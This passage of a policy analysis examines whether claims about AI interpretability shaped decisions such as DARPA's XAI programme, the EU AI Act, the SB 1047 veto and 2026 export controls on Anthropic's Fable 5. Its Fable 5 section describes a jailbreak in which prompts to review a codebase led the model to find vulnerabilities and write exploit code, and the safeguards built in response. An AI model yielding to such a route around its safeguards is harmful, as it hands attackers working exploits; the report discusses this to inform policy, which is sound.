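The mathematics is sound. The theorem would count against a law requiring a short, exact account of everything a large network does, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires one. The paper describes Article 13 of the AI Act as requiring explanations that let users interpret the output while the system stays accurate, although the article requires explanatory information only where applicable. An explanation of a single decision can also be both short and exact. For example, "With $3,000 less debt you would have been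 approved" is either true or false of the bank's model, however many parameters the model has.

*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) makes the opposite error, stating that the AI Act does not refer to explainability and focuses on transparency instead. The paper cites the Commission's 2021 proposal, which had no right to an explanation, but Parliament had by then endorsed a text that included one. The paper's other criticism, that the Act sets no precise threshold of explainability, was correct and still is.

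These examples come from a handful of papers and articles, so they don't show how common such mistakes are. Syed and colleagues avoid this confusion in their survey of AI agents, which treats mechanistic interpretability and legal explanations in separate sections. They expect companies to satisfy explanation rules mainly by reconstructing an agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and results, rather than presenting its written chain of thought as the explanation. They consider a full mechanistic understanding of an agent's behaviour over long tasks far beyond current methods.

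### The case that loose usage does harm

One objection to loose wording is that if a regulator accepts any readable account as "interpretability", people may believe that a company understands a model when it has only described it. Nannini and colleagues cite research in which tailored explanations deceived people by sounding factual and fitting what they already believed. Ramachandram and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which laypeople based their trust on how faithfully an explanation represented the model, while experts trusted explanations that matched their prior knowledge. That is worrying for hospitals, where the reader is usually an expert.

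These studies show that bad explanations mislead people, but they don't show that a policy's wording caused anyone to accept one. The closest case is a16z's claim to lawmakers about the black-box problem, but that claim was false rather than imprecisely worded. It is reasonable to fear false assurance, but little direct evidence links it to terminology.

A second complaint is that consultants and software vendors can sell explanation tools to companies that misunderstand their duties. *Explainable AI for EU AI Act compliance audits*, by four employees of the consultancy Protiviti (Damen, Wiersma and colleagues), recommends XAI for checking transparency, oversight and fairness. XAI can help with all three, but a firm that advises on compliance benefits when clients think they need more of it. A bank that bought such a tool for a simple scorecard would waste its money. Neither Protiviti's article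 nor Raconteur's gives figures on how much companies have spent this way.

Nannini and colleagues did find a mismatch between what researchers study and what organisations use. But they attribute it to the research community's own incentives, since algorithmic work on deep learning brings publications and recognition. Better definitions in a national strategy might help a little, but they wouldn't change what journals and conferences reward.

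The best evidence of harm concerns companies complying with the law by telling a plausible story. Nannini and colleagues warn that when the law lets a company decide what form an explanation takes, the company can choose the easiest one and highlight whatever makes its system look acceptable. They name no company that did this, but Dun & Bradstreet's answer to CK fits the description. The company said it had given certain data equal weighting, which sounded like an explanation but didn't account for the refusal.

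Adding the word "accurate" to the GDPR's wording would have given the data protection authority a clearer basis for rejecting the company's answer, and might have shortened the dispute that followed. The CFPB's 2023 circular on inaccurate reasons for refusing credit dealt with a similar problem. Two examples don't establish how often this happens, but the known cases probably understate the problem because people who accept a plausible but false explanation have no reason to complain.

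Better wording in policy texts can't solve the whole problem, however. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (2025) reports a large experiment in which developers struggled to design meaningful explanations for end users, so some poor explanations come from developers who were trying to write good ones.

### The case that it is harmless or useful

Supporters of a broad term can argue that it helps research on model internals get funding. DARPA's XAI programme was mainly about explanations for users, but it also supported David Bau's early work on the internals of networks. If DARPA had limited the programme to explanations that ordinary users could read, it would have needed another reason to support his experiments. This is the clearest documented benefit of using the term loosely, though it is a single case.

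AI Forge's definition of interpretability includes research on model internals but doesn't reserve any awards for it. The definition is broad enough that all the awards under it could go to methods that don't examine a model's internals.

The argument that a broad term wins support from more groups is plausible but harder to prove. A civil rights lawyer who wants refused borrowers to be given reasons and a general who wants predictable drones can both support "explainable AI". The term stayed in NIST's framework when the second Trump administration asked for the removal of references to diversity and misinformation. Its breadth may have helped, since nobody associated it with only one side, but no public record shows that an official kept it for that reason. National security would probably have justified research on model internals under any name.

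Loose wording has also left room for better methods. EU legislators adopted the GDPR in 2016, a year before researchers introduced SHAP. Because they asked for meaningful information and not for a particular technique, the court could apply the same words in 2025 to require an account of the procedure a company had actually applied. If they had prescribed the best method of 2016, companies might still be using it. But the loose wording also let Dun & Bradstreet give a poor answer and led to years of uncertainty.

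*False Sense of Security* rejects this trade-off, arguing that precise guidance might have served developers better than none, even if it turned out to be somewhat wrong, because companies now have to guess what regulators will accept. This is persuasive for duties that already apply to a company, which has to know whether it is complying, but less so for research, where nobody needs to know in advance which method will work.

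### What a clearer text would contain

Legislators can avoid both vague terms and prescribed methods by specifying who receives the explanation, what that person must be able to do with it, and how somebody else can check it. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, for example, tell organisations in their guidance to explain a decision to the person it affects. Orgad and colleagues similarly think researchers should name the audience for a finding and the decision it supports. They point out that developers and doctors need different things, and that policymakers rely on summaries of fairness or compliance for a whole system.

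Checks on explanations are the part most often missing. In *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Marco Almada argues that disclosure about how companies develop and use a system should come before explanations, because it makes them much harder to manipulate. If a bank has documented its data, tests and approval rules, an inspector can check the reason it gave an applicant against those records. In *Meaningful XAI based on user-centric design methodology*, Winston Maxwell proposes that European standards bodies develop a framework for meaningful explanations and that the Commission harmonise the requirements scattered across EU law.

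Policy texts would remove most of the ambiguity if they stated each purpose in a separate sentence, even without an agreed definition of interpretability. A credit rule could require the lender to tell the applicant which changes would have altered the result, and to keep the test runs that prove it. A research call could require teams to show that a finding about a model's internals improves predictions of its behaviour compared with ordinary testing. A SHAP ranking might help a lender meet the first requirement, but it couldn't meet the second because SHAP doesn't examine the model's internals.

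## Has any rule or funding decision turned on a claim about interpretability?

Two funding decisions probably depended on claims about interpretability. DARPA created its Explainable AI programme in 2016 because it believed that people could not understand the machine-learning systems they used, and the White House asked for interpretability research in 2025 because it believed that nobody understood frontier models well enough. No binding rule clearly depended on such a claim, although EU legislators gave opacity as a reason for one duty in the AI Act. There is no sign that a16z's false claim about the black-box problem changed any decision.

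### A test for influence

Whether a decision turned on a claim depends on what would have happened without it. Nobody can rerun a veto or a budget with one argument removed, so a verdict has to rest on indirect evidence. Four conditions make a reasonable test:

1. Somebody made the claim before the decision.
2. The people who decided knew of it.
3. Their stated reasons, or the changes between their drafts, reflect it.
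4. Other causes would not have been enough to produce the same decision.

Suppose a minister reads that AI is a black box, repeats the phrase at a press conference and funds a laboratory in her own constituency. Her decision meets the first three conditions. If she had already promised the laboratory to local voters, it fails the fourth, because the claim made no difference. The third condition can also mislead, because officials sometimes leave out their real reasons. Their failure to mention a claim weakens the case that it influenced them but does not disprove it.

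Each verdict here has a confidence level. High means at least a 90% chance that the verdict is right, moderate means between 70% and 90%, and low means below 70%. These levels are judgements based on the public evidence, not calculations.

### DARPA's 2016 programme

DARPA's call for XAI proposals meets all four conditions. The agency itself claimed that machine-learning systems were becoming more capable, but that military users would get limited value from them until the systems could explain their decisions. The first national AI research plan came out after the call, so its publication can't have prompted the call, though officials may have seen drafts.

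The main alternative causes are the rapid progress of deep learning and the Pentagon's interest in autonomous vehicles. Either could explain why DARPA spent more on AI, but not why it funded research on explanation. Without the claim about interpretability, the agency would probably have spent the money on something else. We therefore have high confidence that the funding decision depended on that claim.

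This finding is modest because almost any programme to solve a problem depends on the belief that the problem exists, and few people in 2016 disputed that this one did. The claim was also about explanations for users, so David Bau's early research on network internals received money that DARPA had justified on other grounds.

### The 2025 Action Plan and AI Forge

The White House's Action Plan raises two separate questions: whether its passage on interpretability depended on the belief that people understand frontier models poorly, and whether a particular outside group persuaded the White House to include the passage.

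The administration asked the public in February 2025 what the plan should contain, and had received more than 10,000 comments by mid-March. Comments from four prominent organisations show how differently respondents treated interpretability.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made the most detailed case for interpretability. In *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, published a week after the plan, FAS says it had asked for open resources, standard benchmarks and a repository of explanation techniques. It had also wanted agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organisations to look for weaknesses in critical systems.

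FAS did not claim to have caused the passage. It called the attention to interpretability "a promising step", but wrote that another part of the plan, a toolbox for agencies buying AI, "closely mirrors our recommendation". If FAS had seen a similar match on interpretability, it would probably have said so. The proposals FAS lists include none of the plan's three recommendations on interpretability, although the plan's hackathon partly resembles FAS's idea of testing critical systems.

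Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) uses the word "interpretability" once in its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). It argues there that the government should keep paying for basic research, and gives interpretability as one example of what federal money achieves. The document's four main priorities were open innovation, scientific research, evidence-based policy and expertise in government.

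Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) contains 26 recommendations, none on interpretability. But the group argued that businesses will fully embrace AI only when it can reliably avoid major errors, which will take breakthroughs in the science of reliability. It wanted the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI, to lead that work. The White House later made a similar argument, that unpredictable models are hard to use in national security, and proposed interpretability research as part of the solution.

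Anthropic publishes a lot of interpretability research, but its submission focused on other subjects, including tests for national security risks, export controls, security at AI companies and energy supply. Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability came out in April, after the consultation had closed and three months before the plan. He and the White House described the problem in similar terms, but he asked the government for light disclosure rules and export controls rather than a research programme.

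Officials could also have written the passage without drawing on any one submission, since CNAS, the National Security Commission on AI and Biden's 2024 memorandum had all linked interpretability research to national security.

The link from the plan to AI Forge is much better documented. In its guide for applicants, DARPA quotes the White House's recommendation, gives the page number, and says the roadmap builds on "conversations with its authors". This shows where DARPA got its topics, but not where the White House got them.

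Here too, a similarity between ideas could easily be mistaken for influence. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the DARPA programme in July 2025 and hoped it would cover more subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions between several AI agents. When DARPA published its challenges the next year, one was to protect groups of agents from manipulation. IAPS may have had some effect, but any of the companies and agencies at DARPA's January workshop could also have raised the subject.

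The White House justified the passage by saying that frontier models are poorly understood, and the passage would make little sense without that claim. The other two subjects of AI Forge, control and robustness, depend on it much less. DARPA justifies research on control by the risk that an agent's learned goals diverge from what its operator intends, and research on robustness by the risk that adversaries will tamper with training data or attack a system in use. An administration that wanted reliable military AI would probably have funded both anyway, so without the claim about interpretability, AI Forge would probably have had two subjects instead of three.

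The decision to include interpretability depended on the claim (moderate confidence). The evidence does not show that any submission to the consultation was responsible for the decision.

### Explanation duties in the EU AI Act

EU legislators heard many claims about opacity while they negotiated the AI Act between 2021 and 2024. Some came from the Commission's own scientists, so the first two conditions of the test are easy to meet. The remaining question is whether the negotiators weakened the duties because they believed companies couldn't comply.

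The drafters made two relevant changes, one of which replaced "fully" with "properly" in the passage on how well human supervisors should understand a system. Concern about feasibility probably played some part, although drafters tend to avoid absolute words in any law.

The second and more important change was that negotiators dropped the Parliament's stricter version of Article 13. Explanations other than interpretability are stronger here. Many companies and governments wanted lighter duties of every kind, and returning to the Commission's wording is an easy way for negotiators to settle a disagreement. They negotiated mostly in closed meetings, where the reasons for changes in wording rarely become public. As a rough guess, the provision would have had a one in four chance of surviving if interpretability tools had been better. For the weakening as a whole, influence from claims about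 interpretability is possible but not shown, and confidence in this verdict is low.

A claim about opacity may also have strengthened the Act. In recital 72, legislators gave opacity as a reason for the transparency duty in Article 13. No other binding rule comes closer to passing the test. But EU product law often requires manufacturers to supply instructions, so a bank buying a credit-scoring system would probably have received them even if every model were easy to read. The claim may have added only the words about interpreting the system's output.

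The 2026 decision to postpone Article 13 did not turn on interpretability, since late standards and slow national preparations were enough to explain it.

### Open-weight models after the a16z letter

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of publishing a model's weights. a16z and its co-signatories wrote to Biden four days later, on 3 November, so their letter can't have caused the review, though it could have influenced the result.

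The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, published its report on open model weights on 30 July 2024. The agency advised against restricting them at that point because it did not have enough evidence to justify restrictions. It also recommended that the government collect evidence on the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

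The officials' advice was close to what a16z wanted, but the reason they gave was the lack of evidence of harm, and they kept the option of restrictions open. If they had accepted that the industry had solved the black-box problem, they could have argued that anyone who downloaded a model would be able to find its dangerous behaviour, which would have been a strong reason to rule out restrictions for good.

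Supporters of open models also had better arguments, which did not depend on anyone being able to read a model's reasoning. In its 2025 submission, Stanford HAI cited the Commerce report and wrote that open weights let researchers adapt models, reproduce results and examine systems for risks. It also pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek to argue that American restrictions would isolate American developers without doing much to slow China.

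The Trump administration's Action Plan encouraged companies to release open-weight models while acknowledging that people understand frontier systems poorly. This is the best evidence that officials' support for open models did not depend on the claim that the models are transparent.

The verdict is no, with high confidence. Individual officials may have believed a16z, but the policy had enough support without them.

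### The veto of SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, including a way to shut a model down. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered models according to their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a company was using its system in a high-risk setting. He feared the bill would give the public a false sense of security.

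Newsom said nothing about interpretability. He wanted regulation to follow evidence about what AI systems can do, but people can gather that evidence by testing models without understanding their internals.

In opposing the bill, a16z claimed that developers would have to prove their models could never cause harm. If that had been true, the state of interpretability would have mattered a great deal, because nobody can prove what a model will never do without a very deep understanding of how it works. However, legislators had amended the bill in August to require reasonable care, a familiar and much weaker legal standard, and Newsom didn't repeat a16z's claim in his message.

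His stated reasons may not be complete. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law based mainly on disclosure. It also selects developers partly by the computing power they use, so his objection to size can't have been decisive by itself. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, as had prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Their opposition was probably as important as his stated reasons.

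These causes were enough to produce the veto, and there is no evidence that anyone told Newsom the black-box problem was solved. It is therefore very unlikely that the veto depended on that claim.

### The 2026 export controls on Fable 5

The US government intervened directly against a frontier model in June 2026. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

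Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

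Anthropic said officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. In its first statement, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of this. The method mostly involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic added that the vulnerabilities found this way were minor and already known.

Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), after the government had lifted the controls. It attributed the discovery to researchers at Amazon, whose prompts had led the model to identify several vulnerabilities. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail Anthropic had not mentioned on 12 June. Anthropic tested other models and reported that many less capable ones could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.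 The company had an obvious interest in this result, but other people could check it by repeating the prompts.

All of this is evidence about behaviour, because the researchers typed requests and recorded what the model wrote. Nobody is reported to have found a feature for deception or probed the model's activations.

Government officials gave a slightly different account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that a phone call had not prompted the order (S&P Global, 2026). He said "it was based on our evaluation of the risks" of making the model widely available. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He also said the order had needed no formal approval from other departments.

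CAISI may therefore have had evidence that the public hasn't seen. Some of it could have come from model internals, but the way the dispute ended makes this unlikely. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the key was to satisfy officials that bad actors could not easily get around the guardrails. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says they agreed that both were extremely strong. Some classifiers read a model's activations as well as its text, and Anthropic doesn't say whether this one does, but even if it does, it was built to fix the problem and wasn't evidence that the problem existed.

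The company has since proposed a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It would have four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

A government could apply all four without knowing anything about the network's internals. That seems right for this problem, because officials wanted to know what an attacker could get from the model, not what the model intended.

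Politics is the strongest rival explanation for the order. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* describes an earlier dispute in which Anthropic refused to let its systems be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told agencies to stop working with the company, the defence secretary designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Brad Carson, ARI's president, said officials must protect such decisions from "impulse and political favoritism". Officials may have been quicker to act against Anthropic because of this history, although the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month.

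The order was far broader than the evidence known to support it, which was a few prompts and answers. As an essay in the Harvard Law Review notes, Commerce imposed the licence requirement on the two models themselves and did not refer to individual outputs. A reliable way to examine the models' internals might have shown officials whether the jailbreak was an isolated weakness or a sign of wider ones, but nobody had such a method.

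Whichever explanation is right, no claim about interpretability appears in the record. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to ensure "alignment across the US Government". He meant agreement between agencies, not the alignment that AI safety researchers study. The answer is no, but with moderate confidence because the government has not published its own assessment.

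### The verdicts together

| Decision | Claim that might have mattered | Evidence of influence | Rival causes | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's XAI programme, 2016 | Users can't understand machine-learning systems | DARPA made the claim and designed the programme around it | Progress in AI; interest in autonomous vehicles | Yes | High |
| Interpretability in the Action Plan and AI Forge, 2025–2026 | Nobody understands frontier models well | The White House gave it as the reason, and DARPA cites the plan | Military demand for reliable AI, which explains the other two subjects | Yes, for the interpretability part; no submission shown to be the source | Moderate |
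| Weaker duties in the EU AI Act, 2021–2024 | Companies can't make complex models fully understandable | "Fully" became "properly" | Pressure for lighter duties; compromise | Possible, not shown | Low |
| Policy on open weights, 2023–2025 | The industry has solved the black-box problem | None; officials later supported open models while calling frontier systems poorly understood | Lack of evidence of harm; competition with China | No | High |
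| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | The same claim | None | Objections to the bill's scope; lobbying | No | High |
| Export controls on Fable 5, 2026 | None on record | The known evidence came from prompts and outputs | Cybersecurity fears; the dispute with Anthropic | No | Moderate |

### Why influence is hard to prove

Governments often make the relevant decisions in private. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic by letter, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials increasingly make major policy this way. There is no public transcript of DARPA's conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. When officials do publish their reasons, they tend to choose persuasive ones, which may differ from the reasons they acted on.

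Another difficulty is that many people propose the same thing. Suppose that, before comparing the texts, a researcher puts the chance that a particular submission caused the interpretability passage at 5%. If it did cause the passage, there is a 90% chance that both would call for interpretability research. But there might be a 40% chance of this even without any influence, because the subject was already popular. After finding that the two texts agree, the researcher should raise the estimate only to

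(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 0.11.

A more distinctive match would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the submission had proposed an unusual detail, such as a hackathon run by the same departments, and that the White House would copy it half the time if it was following the submission but invent it independently only 1% of the time. The estimate would then rise to

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.72.

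The numbers are invented, but they show why the FAS comments, which have little in common with the plan beyond the subject, aren't enough to show that FAS influenced it. They also suggest what to look for in the other 10,000 submissions.

Claims can also affect policy before governments make a decision. Schumer's explainability requirement, for example, had become a question for Senate committees within a year. If his colleagues had concluded in private that nobody could comply, a claim about interpretability would have stopped a rule before anyone drafted it. The test would miss this because it starts from decisions that governments made.

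### What a null result shows

The three verdicts of "no" suggest that a16z's claim was not decisive. It should have had the most effect on open-weight policy, but officials there gave other reasons and, in the Action Plan, contradicted it. The claim may still have reassured some readers.

They don't show that claims about interpretability rarely matter. Suppose that a share p of all AI policy decisions turned on such claims. The chance of finding none in three decisions chosen at random would be

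(1 − p)³,

which falls below 5% only when p is more than about 63%. The result would therefore be compatible with a very wide range of rates. These cases are not a random sample either, since they are prominent decisions that somebody had already connected with opacity or with AI safety.

Less prominent decisions may be more likely to have depended on a claim about interpretability. The CFPB's 2022 circular on complex algorithms, for instance, responded directly to a claim that some technology is too opaque to understand, and there would have been little need for the circular without that claim. But it was only guidance on an existing rule, and the bureau has since withdrawn it.

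The Fable 5 case is also weak evidence about whether future decisions will rely on interpretability. Officials relied on prompts and outputs in June 2026 partly because no method of reading a model's internals could have answered their question. If researchers develop one, a government might base a similar order on its results.
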